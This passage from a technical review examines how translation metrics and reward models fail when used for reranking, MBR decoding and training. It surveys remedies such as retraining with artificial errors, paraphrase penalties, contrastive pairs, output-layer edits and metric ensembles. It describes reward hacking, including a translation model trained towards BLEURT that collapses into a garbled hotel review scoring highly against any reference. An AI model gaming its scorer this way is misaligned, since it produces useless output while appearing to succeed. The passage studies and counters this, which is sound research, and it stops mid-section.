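| Version | Chosen with BLEURT: BLEURT / BLEU | Chosen with COMET: COMET / BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +7.4 / −1.4 | +8.0 / −0.5 |
| Probabilistic | +6.9 / −1.4 | +7.6 / −0.9 |
| Model-based | +7.5 / −1.8 | +8.0 / −0.8 |

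The three versions behave almost alike, but the table shows only the metrics that moved furthest apart. When COMET chose the output, chrF, BLEURT, BERTScore and CometKiwi all rose too, and only BLEU fell. Some of the gain may be real, since Soetedjo and colleagues collected no human ratings that could rule this out. A weak translation model like M2M100 also leaves more room for improvement than Gemini did.

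Their results don't support their further conclusion that a larger pool makes overfitting worse by giving the procedure more chances to exploit the metric's quirks. They kept the number of candidates at 256 and varied only the number of pseudo-references, from 4 to 256. With more pseudo-references, the scores of the other metrics rose. When they used COMET to choose the output, for example, BLEU rose from 21.9 to 22.7 and BLEURT from 56.5 to 57.1.

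This is expected, since extra pseudo-references average out some errors. Extra candidates should instead increase how much the scorer overestimates the winner, as they did in the quality-plus-error model. So the warning about larger pools is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Pombal and colleagues come closer to testing whether larger candidate pools hurt translation quality. They repeated their analysis with 50 candidates instead of 20 and reached similar conclusions, but they also switched to the larger Tower model and relied on automatic scores. Kovacs and colleagues had human ratings but always used 128 samples. To test the effect of pool size directly, researchers could collect human ratings of translations chosen from pools of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates.

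### Training towards a scorer

A scorer can do much more damage when it trains the generator than when it only chooses among samples. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, took ordinary translation models and trained them further with minimum risk training. For a source $x$ with reference $y$, this method tries to reduce the expected loss

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)\, L(\hat{y}, y)$$

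Here $\hat{y}$ is a possible translation, $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and the loss $L$ is low when the metric gives $\hat{y}$ a high score. Minimum risk training changes the model's probabilities so that the model produces high-scoring translations more often. MBR also minimises an expected loss, but it does so by choosing the best candidate without changing the probabilities.

Training an English-to-German model to maximize its BLEURT score raised that score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell from about 28 to zero. The model had learned to output nearly the same garbled hotel review, praising the location and staff, for many different source texts. Its two most common outputs, which were almost identical, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 translations in the test set.

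These sentences get high BLEURT scores against any reference. The hotel review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such sentences universal translations. They found others for BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text. With BARTScore, the German-to-English model produced "Mallorca!" over and over.

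The translation model's training data contain many hotel reviews, which probably made this kind of sentence easy for the model to find. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training data have a similar imbalance, but they didn't retrain BLEURT on different data. Training towards BLEURT remained stable for translation into English, and training towards COMET did not cause a collapse in any of the six directions they tested. For English to German, training towards COMET raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%.

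#### Could reranking choose the hotel review?

Reranking can choose a universal translation only if the model samples it. If a model gives the hotel review a probability of one in a billion for an unrelated source, the chance of finding it among 128 samples is about one in eight million. Training doesn't have this protection, because each update can make a high-scoring kind of sentence slightly more probable, and after thousands of updates a very improbable output can become the usual one.

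If such a sentence did get into the pool, it could well be chosen, because it would score highly against every pseudo-reference and averaging wouldn't remove the error. The translations that Kovacs and colleagues chose with BLEURT had an average BLEURT score of 0.82 against human references, slightly lower than the hotel review's score against "123". This comparison is only an indication, because the two studies used different languages and perhaps different versions of BLEURT, and Yan and colleagues did not test reranking.

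Developers can also use a scorer to select training data, which affects the model less directly. Pombal and colleagues used different QE metrics to select 80,000 examples each from a collection of 10 million translated sentences, and trained a small Gemma model on each selection. The metrics again gave higher scores to the models trained on their own selections. But for English to Chinese, data selected with CometKiwi raised chrF from 24.4 to 26.6 and COMET from 76.8 to 79.3, compared with a random selection. Both kinds of metric rose, which suggests a real improvement. The sentences already existed, so the model could not generate text during selection to exploit the scorer.

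### Has a penalty for harmless rewording changed an output?

None of these five studies traces whether penalising a paraphrase too heavily changed the output. Wrong numbers in the chosen outputs show that the scorer is insensitive to such errors, and inflated scores show metric bias. Penalties for harmless rewording might have caused some of the bad choices, but the studies were not designed to separate that cause from the others.

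The nearest measurement comes from Amrhein and Sennrich, who compared two human translations of each sentence. COMET gave the two sets of translations almost equal average MBR scores, but the two scores for a single sentence differed by 0.111 on average, in either direction. This is three times the average drop for a wrong number, so a difference between two human wordings can easily outweigh a wrong year. Some of the difference may reflect quality, since one translator may have done better on a given sentence, but no one rated the pairs to check.

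For the Chinese sentence about the seller, the pool contained two translations in which the rater found no error. One reads "The seller said he hadn't shipped it, but could ship it that afternoon." The other says that the item "was not ready yet" and would ship that afternoon. MetricX compared the translations with the human reference and gave these two error scores of 0.438 and 0.264, where lower is better. It gave the wrong translation about stock 0.259. The wrong translation therefore ranked above both, beating the closer one by 0.005, while the two error-free translations differed by 0.174.

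MBR with MetricX chose a wrong translation over both correct ones. MetricX may have penalised the wording of the correct translations, or it may have overrated the wrong one so much that it would have been chosen even without that penalty. The scores alone are not enough to tell which happened.

An experiment could test whether rewording a good translation can make it lose to a worse one. Researchers would take a pool in which a good translation wins, paraphrase the winner, and have people confirm that the paraphrase is equal in meaning and quality. They would then replace the winner with the paraphrase, keep the other candidates and all the pseudo-references fixed, and run the selection again. If a worse translation now won, the change of wording would have caused it.

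## Can training make a scorer less brittle?

Developers can change a scorer's training in three ways to make it less brittle. They can add edited texts, each with its own rating, such as the "1980" version of the sentence about Green with a low rating. They can add a penalty that grows with the gap between the scores of a text and its paraphrase, such as the "left" and "quit" versions of that sentence. Or they can add pairs of texts that look much alike but differ in quality, and label the better one, for example by pairing the 1970 and 1980 versions and labelling 1970 as better.

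### Adding edited examples with ratings

Amrhein and Sennrich suspected that COMET overlooked wrong numbers because such errors were rare in its training data. They took the original data, about 640,000 rated translations from 2017 to 2019, and added roughly 61,000 copies with an error in a number or name. Each copy got the original's rating minus a fixed penalty rather than a new human rating. They trained three models, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations.

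The largest penalty worked best. For several kinds of error, the retrained model was more sensitive to a wrong number or name than to a misspelled noun, which reversed the original pattern. But changing one digit, as in 1970 to 1980, still lowered the score much less than changing one letter of a noun. Adding more artificial examples didn't help. Retraining hardly changed the model's agreement with human rankings of whole systems.

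Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that the encoder already gives different numbers very similar vectors before COMET's training begins, and that further training can't easily separate them. They cite a finding that language models are bad at filling in how many legs a bird has, but they didn't test this explanation on COMET.

#### Is word overlap a better remedy?

Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, trained COMET with a larger share of artificial errors in names and numbers, 40% of the training data. They compared this with two ways of giving COMET information about which words the translation shares with the reference. One version received the BLEU and chrF scores as extra inputs. The other received a label on each token, "OK" if it matched the reference and "BAD" if it didn't.

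They tested the models on DEMETR and on ACES, a test set with about 36,000 examples in 146 language pairs. The ACES score is a weighted sum over ten error categories, and higher is better.

| Version of COMET | Correlation with human ratings | DEMETR pairs ranked correctly | ACES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.321 | 93.7% | 9.8 |
| With artificial errors | 0.322 | 93.7% | 11.7 |
| With BLEU and chrF as inputs | 0.323 | 95.6% | 7.9 |
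| With marked tokens | 0.334 | 96.2% | 10.3 |

The artificial errors helped on ACES but not on DEMETR, while the BLEU and chrF inputs did the opposite. The two test sets probably differ in how the correct translation is worded. In DEMETR, the added error is the only difference between the two translations, so the wrong one usually shares fewer words with the reference. In ACES's undertranslation category, BLEU ranks the correct translation first only about 7% of the time, so the wrong one must usually share more words with the reference.

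On those undertranslation examples, the original COMET was right about 54% of the time, the version trained with artificial errors about 60%, and the version with BLEU and chrF as inputs 41%. Extra information about shared words helps a scorer detect a wrong digit, but it also makes the scorer more likely to penalize a correct translation that uses different words. The marked tokens carry the same risk, because a harmless synonym is also marked "BAD".

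Newer metrics have also been trained on artificial examples. MetricX-23 was trained on only two kinds, empty translations and exact copies of the reference. *MetricX-24* (2024) describes a wider set, which includes translations with a sentence missing or with 20% to 80% of the words cut from the end. It assigns each kind an MQM score. Exact copies of the reference get a perfect score, which COMET's design doesn't guarantee.

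### Penalising gaps between paraphrases

Artificial errors teach a scorer what to punish, but they don't teach it to leave a good paraphrase alone. Huang and Baldwin suggested turning their self-consistency test into an extra term in a metric's training loss, and left this to future work. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues added a term of this kind to a reward model. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(f(x,y)-f(x,\tilde{y}))^2\big]$$

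Here $f$ is the reward model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ a response, $s$ its human rating, and $\tilde{y}$ a paraphrase of the response. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the training data. The first term is the usual squared error, which pulls the score towards the rating. The second term is zero when the response and its paraphrase get the same score, and it grows with the square of the difference between the two scores. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term and was 10 in the main experiments.

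For comparison, they also tried plain augmentation, which simply gives the paraphrase the original's rating:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x,y)-s)^2 + (f(x,\tilde{y})-s)^2\big]$$

Suppose the human rating is 3. One reward model scores the response 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5, while a second scores both 2.5. Under plain augmentation, both models have a loss of 0.5, although only the second is consistent. Under the regularised loss, the first has a loss of 10.25 and the second 0.25.

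Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained all their models on ratings of open-ended conversations and used Llama-3-70B to paraphrase the responses. They then tested the models on the edits described earlier, from typos to swapped answer formats. Each table cell gives accuracy on the unedited texts, accuracy on the edited texts, and the drop in percentage points.

| Type of prompt | Standard | Augmented | Regularised |
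|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 (15.3) | 93.0 → 80.8 (12.2) | 90.5 → 82.6 (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 (16.6) | 67.5 → 54.6 (12.9) | 66.4 → 57.7 (8.7) |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 (9.2) | 79.8 → 72.6 (7.2) | 78.9 → 73.1 (5.8) |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 (20.7) | 85.2 → 67.0 (18.2) | 84.9 → 69.1 (15.8) |

The regularised model had the smallest drop in accuracy from unedited to edited texts in every category, but partly because it was less accurate on unedited texts. For Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on edited texts and 3.1 from lower accuracy on unedited ones. For Safety, the regularised model was less accurate than the standard one on both kinds of text, so its smaller drop is no advantage. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of safety examples in the training data. They also argue that accuracy on edited texts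 is the better guide to quality, because a model can do well on the original benchmark by overfitting to it.

Although the method trains on paraphrases, most of the gain came on edits that the model had never seen in training, such as quoting the better answer before the prompt. When the edit was a paraphrase, the drop shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points for Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 for Safety, but it barely changed for Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4) and grew for Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). The penalty may therefore work more by making the model react less to surface features in general than by teaching it what a paraphrase is.

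### When a paraphrase is wrong

The penalty is appropriate only if the paraphrase means the same as the original. If the paraphrasing model mistakenly changes the meaning, training teaches the scorer to ignore a real difference.

Take a simple case in which answers with the right year deserve a rating of 4 and answers with the wrong year a rating of 2. The training data contain equal numbers of both, correctly rated. Let $p$ be the score the model gives for the right year and $q$ the score for the wrong one. Now suppose that in a share $w$ of the right-year answers, the paraphrase accidentally has the wrong year. The regularised loss for one answer of each kind is then

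$$(p-4)^2 + (q-2)^2 + \alpha w\,(p-q)^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the gap between the two scores that training aims for:

$$p - q = \frac{2}{1+2\alpha w}$$

With plain augmentation, the faulty paraphrases get a rating of 4 and pull $q$ upwards. The same calculation gives a gap of $4/(2+w)$.

| Share of faulty paraphrases | Regularised, α = 10 | Regularised, α = 1 | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
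| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 1.67 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.95 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.90 |

The strong penalty makes the model consistent but also vulnerable to errors in the paraphrases. With $\alpha$ at 10, faults in only 5% of the paraphrases halve the gap between the scores for a right and a wrong year. Plain augmentation is hardly affected, because each faulty paraphrase is one badly rated example among many good ones.

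The share in the table covers only answers where the year matters, so a paraphrasing model that is right 99% of the time could still do damage if its mistakes were concentrated on numbers or on words such as "may" and "must".

The regularised reward model's lower accuracy on unedited texts is consistent with harm from faulty paraphrases under a strong penalty, but doesn't prove it. That can't be the only cause, because plain augmentation also lost 4.8 points on Safety.

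### Training on contrasting pairs

A scorer is less likely to lose its sensitivity if its training also includes small changes that do matter. The NLI experiment by Chen, Ji and Evans suggested this, since training on both synonyms and antonyms avoided the side effect of training on synonyms alone.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, apply the idea to reward models with a method called Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing the rest as little as possible. The original and the rewrite form a pair in which the better answer is known.

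Crome also needs pairs of answers that should tie. Srivastava and colleagues point out that paraphrasing an answer can accidentally change its content, as in the example with the wrong year, so they mainly create ties by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. An answer with "1970" and one with "1980" are equally useless to someone who asked how to boil an egg, so the tie is correct and no one has to check whether the answers mean the same thing.

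With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, the loss for each kind of pair is

$$\text{winner known: } -\log\sigma(\Delta) \qquad\qquad \text{tie: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

For a pair with a known winner, $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and the loss falls as $\Delta$ grows. For a tie, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. Before training, the researchers discarded artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model already judged correctly and confidently.

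In the best set-up, based on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% with standard training to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. Accuracy rose most on Safety (77.5% to 87.1%), followed by Chat Hard (63.6% to 72.3%) and Reasoning (85.9% to 94.4%), but fell on Chat from 97.9% to 97.5%. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, this training raised average accuracy on unedited texts.

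It is less clear that Crome reduced the model's brittleness. reWordBench had not yet been released, so Crome was tested on a reconstruction, where it was more accurate for 21 of 23 edits. But editing the texts still reduced its accuracy by 19.8% of its original value, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of its advantage over RRM on edited texts therefore comes from being more accurate to begin with.

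The ties helped, since every version trained with them did better than one trained only on pairs with a known winner. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. On the edited texts, the best result came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one and labelling the two as equal.

#### NLI models as translation metrics

NLI models have already been trained on contrasts of this kind. In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) used such models directly as translation metrics, usually by averaging the entailment probabilities in the two directions.

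Their test checks whether the scorer rates a correct paraphrase above a near copy of the reference that contains an error. In one example, the reference says that trade has grown to more than 100 billion dollars a year. The paraphrase spells out "one hundred billion dollars", and the near copy changes the figure to 814 billion. To pass, a scorer must penalize the wrong figure more than the change in wording. The table gives the share of pairs in which the scorer rated the paraphrase higher, and the correlation between its scores and human ratings of ordinary translations.

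| Scorer | Paraphrase preferred | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Two NLI models | 85.0% and 86.6% | 0.45 and 0.44 |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 0.71 |
| COMET | 67.4% | 0.68 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 0.62 |
| BLEU | 32.9% | 0.38 |

The NLI models did best on the difficult pairs and much worse than the trained metrics on ordinary translations. One reason may be that fluency has little effect on their scores. They mostly performed at chance when the error was a misspelling, jumbled word order or bad grammar, so a reranker that relied on NLI alone might choose a garbled sentence with the right meaning.

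Chen and Eger therefore combined the two kinds of scorer in a weighted average. With a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 on the NLI model, accuracy on the difficult pairs rose by about 15% on average, and correlation with human ratings rose by 5% to 6%. At a weight of 0.2, COMET's correlation improved by only 1.5% and BLEURT's fell, but both became 10% to 20% better at the difficult pairs. These scorers are now old. Both this study and Glushkova and colleagues' evaluated them with prepared pairs and correlations, and neither tested whether the improved scorers chose well from a pool of sampled translations.

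### Editing the output layer

Retraining is slow, and a developer who finds a new weakness may not want to repeat it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last step of a reward model. Most reward models turn a response into a vector $\mathbf{h}$ and compute the reward as $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a fixed list of weights. If a direction in the vector space wrongly raises the reward, a developer can reduce the weight on that direction.

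To find such directions, Liu and colleagues use pairs of a good answer and a flawed copy with the same length and structure. The flaw might be a missing caveat in legal advice or a citation of a false authority. They keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed copy, and average the shift from the good answer's vector to the flawed one's. They do this for the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handles worst. With $P$ as the projection onto the directions found, the new weights are

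$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w} - \alpha P\mathbf{w}$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. At $\alpha = 1$, the directions have no effect on the model's score. Above 1, their weight changes sign, so what used to raise the score now lowers it.

A made-up example with two entries, one for substance and one for polish, shows the difference. Let the weights be 2 and 1.

| Answer (substance, polish) | Before the edit | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
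|---|---|---|---|
| Good and plain (1.0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Flawed and polished (0.7, 1.0) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| Good and polished (1.0, 1.0) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.75 |

The good plain answer now beats the flawed one at either strength. But at 1.25, a good answer loses points for being polished, so the scorer has gone from insensitivity to overpenalisation. Liu and colleagues selected strengths from 1.10 to 2.50 for their eight reward models, all above the strength at which a model would ignore the directions.

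They report that for the targeted flaws, the share of pairs in which the good answer won rose by an average of 21.1 points, 13.7 points more than with the better of two fine-tuning methods that used pairs from the same training set. Their results for the individual models average to a larger gain of about 24 points. On the other flaws, five models improved and three got worse, by up to 1.9 points. Losses were larger on a separate test, where one model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36% to 29%.

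The directions capture more than style. Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction from long and short answers, and removing only that direction barely changed performance on the targeted flaws. Removing the full directions in the same analysis raised performance by 16.7 points. They didn't test whether harmless rewording affects the edited models less, and they state that they haven't used these models to choose outputs or to train a language model.

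### Do hardened scorers choose better outputs?

Amrhein and Sennrich reran MBR with the retrained COMET model. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for how well the numbers in the chosen translations matched the source and how well people's names matched a human translation. F1 combines the share of expected items that were found with the share of found items that were right.

| Output | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
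|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR, original COMET | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR, retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| Beam search, no scorer | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |

All four scores improved, but the retraining closed only 16% to 41% of the gap to beam search. In every column, at least one of BLEU and chrF++ still did better than the retrained model. Part of the remaining gap comes from the random samples, not COMET. For German to English, the automatic check is too coarse to measure how much of the weakness remains, since a human translation scored only 93.2. For English to German, the human translation scored 93.5, clearly ahead of the retrained model. The check covered only numbers and names, so it can't show whether the retrained model scored paraphrases more fairly.

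For reward models, the most direct evidence comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues. They sampled 64 responses to each of about 3,000 prompts from RewardBench and another 3,000 from a second collection. The standard and the regularised reward model each chose one response per prompt, and Llama-3-70B judged which choice was better. They also fine-tuned the language model on responses each reward model chose. The regularised model did better in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%.

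Because the paraphrase penalty is the main difference between the two reward models, this experiment links consistency under paraphrasing to better selected outputs more closely than any other here. However, the 59% is the highest figure across both kinds of test, so the benefit in best-of-64 alone may be smaller. The judge, Llama-3-70B, also wrote the training paraphrases, so it wasn't fully independent, and no people compared the outputs. The researchers report no best-of-64 result for plain augmentation, so we don't know whether the penalty improves selection more than simply adding paraphrases to the training data.

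Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the RewardBench prompts, using pools of different sizes and GPT-4 as the judge. The last column, calculated from their figures, excludes ties.

| Candidates | Crome wins | Standard model wins | Ties | Crome's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
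| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

They take the gains at large N as a sign that Crome resists rare misleading features, which are more likely to turn up in a large pool. But the judge still prefers Crome's choice in about two thirds of the decided cases as the pool grows, so the table doesn't show that Crome's advantage per decision increases. Its win rate grows because ties become rarer, probably because the two reward models pick the same response less often when there are more to choose from.

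Crome also chose better than the standard model and RRM on school mathematics problems, at every pool size tested. That result is harder to attribute to a judge's taste, because each problem has a correct answer.

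## Can decoding be made safer when the scorer stays brittle?

Retraining doesn't fix some errors, and many developers use scorers that they can't retrain. They can still change how the system uses scores to choose an output. Some methods combine several scorers so that one can offset another's errors. Others use a single scorer but rely on it less when a candidate looks unusual or when rewording the candidate changes its score.

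### Averaging ranks over several metrics

If a metric overrates a candidate against every pseudo-reference, adding more pseudo-references doesn't help. Adding a second metric might help if it doesn't make the same mistake. But the two metrics' scores can't simply be averaged, because the metrics use different scales.

Kovacs and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging ranks. Each metric ranks all 128 candidates, using its MBR average if it needs references or its single score if it is a QE model. The system then outputs the candidate with the best average rank over the $M$ metrics:

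$$\hat{y} = \underset{h \in C}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{rank}_m(h)$$

The table illustrates the rule with four translations of the Chinese sentence about the seller, ranked by their published scores, with 1 as the best. It doesn't reproduce the actual selection, because these scores use the human reference where a metric needs one.

| Translation | MetricX | MetricX-QE | XCOMET | CometKiwi-23 | COMET-22 | Average |
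|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "don't have it in stock yet" (wrong) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| "was not ready yet" | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| "said not yet" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| "hadn't shipped it" | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

The wrong translation ranks first on two metrics but last on two others, so it finishes third overall. The winner ranks first on only one metric but reasonably high on all of them.

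Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. This limits the damage from an inflated score, which can at most move a candidate into first place. But it also gives tiny differences too much weight. XCOMET scored all four translations between 0.997 and 1.000, so its ranking of them is nearly arbitrary, yet it counts as much as any other metric's.

#### What human raters found

In the human evaluation described earlier, with 400 segments for each of six language pairs, the best system averaged the ranks of ten metrics, including MetricX, COMET-22, CometKiwi-22, BLEURT, and simpler ones such as BLEU and chrF. For African and Indian languages, Kovacs and colleagues added metrics made for those languages. This ensemble significantly beat greedy decoding overall, which single metrics generally failed to do, and came first for every language pair except English to Hindi.

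For Chinese user reviews, the ensemble kept most of MetricX's gain in fluency and avoided most of its loss in accuracy. The accuracy penalty was 1.23 points with greedy decoding, 2.36 with MetricX alone and 1.35 with the ensemble. The fluency penalty fell from 0.51 with greedy decoding to 0.34 with the ensemble. On news, however, the ensemble's total penalty was slightly higher than greedy decoding's for both German and Chinese, although neither difference was significant.

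It isn't clear which metrics the ensemble needs. A version without the word- and character-counting measures did worse overall, but it also lacked CometKiwi-22, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the counting measures.

#### Why metrics can share errors

Adding a metric helps only if its errors differ from those of the others. Suppose a metric was trained on scores from human raters who often overlooked wrong dates in fluent sentences. Any other metric trained on the same scores can learn the same leniency, even if its network has a different design. Metrics can also share a gap in their training data, such as a lack of sentences with wrong dates. BLEU and chrF don't learn from ratings, so they can't pick up raters' errors, but they penalise paraphrases.

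The earlier formula for averaging errors over pseudo-references also applies to metrics. Suppose ten metrics each have an error variance of 1 on a common scale. Averaging them lowers the variance to 0.28 if the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2, but only to 0.82 if the correlation is 0.8. In the quality-plus-error model with 100 candidates, choosing by one metric gives an average quality of 1.77. Averaging ten metrics would raise this to 2.22 with a correlation of 0.2, but only to 1.86 with a correlation of 0.8.

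Kovacs and colleagues found that related metrics favour each other's choices, though they didn't test whether shared ratings cause shared errors. Selecting with MetricX-QE, the version of MetricX that works without a reference, improved the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.90, while selecting with COMET-22 improved it only to 1.40. An ensemble of MetricX and MetricX-QE would therefore give less protection than one would expect from two metrics.

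### Filtering with QE before MBR

Running MBR with ten metrics takes a lot of compute. Combining scorers in sequence requires less compute. A QE model first scores every candidate against the source, and the system then runs MBR on only the highest-scoring ones.

With 128 candidates, ordinary MBR needs 16,384 comparisons. If the filter keeps 32 candidates, which also serve as the pseudo-references, the system needs 128 QE scores and 1,024 comparisons. That is about 7% as many scores in total.

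The filter can also correct a mistaken majority. Suppose 60 of 100 translations have the wrong year and 40 have the right one, so MBR with an accurate similarity metric would favour the wrong year. If the QE model keeps 14 of the right translations and 11 of the wrong ones, the right year has the majority. This requires a right translation to be more than 1.5 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the filter. MBR could still choose the wrong year if the similarity metric penalises paraphrases among the right translations.

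A filter can also discard a good translation, which the second metric then can't recover. And if the QE model is weak on dates, as CometKiwi-22 was in the Greek test, wrong translations may still be in the majority after filtering.

The choice of metrics seems to matter too. When Kovacs and colleagues filtered with MetricX-QE and then ran MBR with MetricX, raters penalized the output more heavily than greedy decoding's output in all three categories of Chinese text. For manuals, the penalty was 2.76, compared with 1.70 for greedy decoding. A version that used more metrics in the MBR step, including COMET-22 and BLEURT, did better than the MetricX-only version on reviews and manuals but worse on news. Many of these differences could be due to chance.

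### Removing noise from the MBR scores

Soetedjo and colleagues try to clean up a single metric's scores before MBR averages them. They arrange the scores in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, up to 256 of each. They then subtract the table's mean from every score and divide by the standard deviation, though this step alone doesn't change which candidate MBR picks.

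They then apply singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns. If $z_{ij}$ is the standardised score of candidate $i$ against pseudo-reference $j$, the decomposition is

$$z_{ij} = \sum_{k} d_k\, g_{ik}\, w_{jk}$$

Each pattern $k$ has a strength $d_k$, a weight $g_{ik}$ for each candidate and a weight $w_{jk}$ for each pseudo-reference. The method keeps only the strongest one to three patterns, rebuilds the table from them, and picks the candidate whose row has the highest average. With COMET, the strongest pattern alone accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the scores.

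With one pattern, the method amounts to a weighted vote. The average of row $i$ in the rebuilt table is

$$\bar{w}_1 \sum_j w_{j1}\, z_{ij}$$

where $\bar{w}_1$, the average of the weights, is the same for every candidate. Ordinary MBR gives each pseudo-reference an equal vote. Here, a pseudo-reference has more influence if its scores follow the main pattern, and less if they are erratic, perhaps because the text is garbled.

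The method is therefore suited to errors that affect individual pairs of texts, but it offers little protection if the metric overrates a candidate against every pseudo-reference. That error raises the candidate's whole row by the same amount, which is a simple pattern that the method is likely to preserve if it is strong. BLEURT's hotel review, which scored highly against almost anything, could still be selected.

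#### What improved

Soetedjo and colleagues tested the method in the English-to-German set-up described earlier. The table shows how the average score on the other metrics changed compared with ordinary MBR, with 256 pseudo-references.

| Metric used to choose | One pattern | Two patterns | Three patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +0.210 | +0.124 | +0.063 |
| BERTScore | +0.086 | +0.039 | +0.060 |
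| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060 | +0.014 |
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |

These numbers are in standard deviations across the decoding methods being compared, not across individual translations. They are hard to interpret on their own, since the same BLEURT-based system has a value of 0.36 in one comparison and −0.08 in another with different methods.

The effect on the ordinary scores was small. With BLEURT and one pattern, BLEU rose from 21.8 to 22.3, recovering about 40% of the loss from MBR. BLEURT fell from 61.1 to 60.1, still far above its level without MBR. The gains with COMET were smaller, and none of the three COMET values in the table is statistically significant.

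The method gave worse results when BLEU was the metric. For "Do I have to pay any duties or customs?", ordinary MBR chose a sensible German sentence, while the version with one pattern chose one about "duties or duties". Soetedjo and colleagues suggest that scores based on shared words don't separate cleanly into a few patterns. They used only automatic metrics, so it is unknown whether people would prefer the new choices with any of the five.

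### Penalising unusual responses

Best-of-N can lower a response's score when there is reason to distrust the reward model, although it has no pseudo-references to average over. Yu and colleagues lower the scores of responses unlike those the language model usually produces.

They take the vector $T(x,y)$ that one of the reward model's inner layers computes for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. A second, smaller network learns to predict this vector from examples of typical responses. Its prediction, $P(x,y)$, should be close for familiar kinds of text and worse for unfamiliar ones. The system chooses the response with the highest value of

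$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is called pessimistic scoring, because it assumes that the reward for an unusual response is probably too high.

The researchers trained the predictor only on responses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems and a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates.

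| Response chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline described earlier, though accuracy still fell by 1.5 points from its peak. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical response without the reward model worked better than using the reward model with the penalty.

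Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer that also lacked the required final line. Yu and colleagues think the missing line probably made the response look unusual. The same penalty might help less where the format matters less.

The larger predictors matched the reward model's vectors more closely but led to slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger predictors also predicting the vectors of unusual responses well, which makes those responses harder to detect. The choice of vectors to learn mattered more than the predictor's size. With a penalty strength of 0.8 and 512 candidates, accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor learned the reward model's vectors and 74.9% when it learned those of a random network.

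The penalty is unlikely to catch an error in otherwise ordinary text, because a sentence with "1980" looks about as typical as one with "1970". The penalty could also make overpenalisation worse, since a correct answer may lose points for rare wording.

### Choosing less greedily

Soft selection leaves the scores alone but doesn't always output the top candidate. It draws one at random and favours those with higher scores:

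$$P(\text{choose } h_i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

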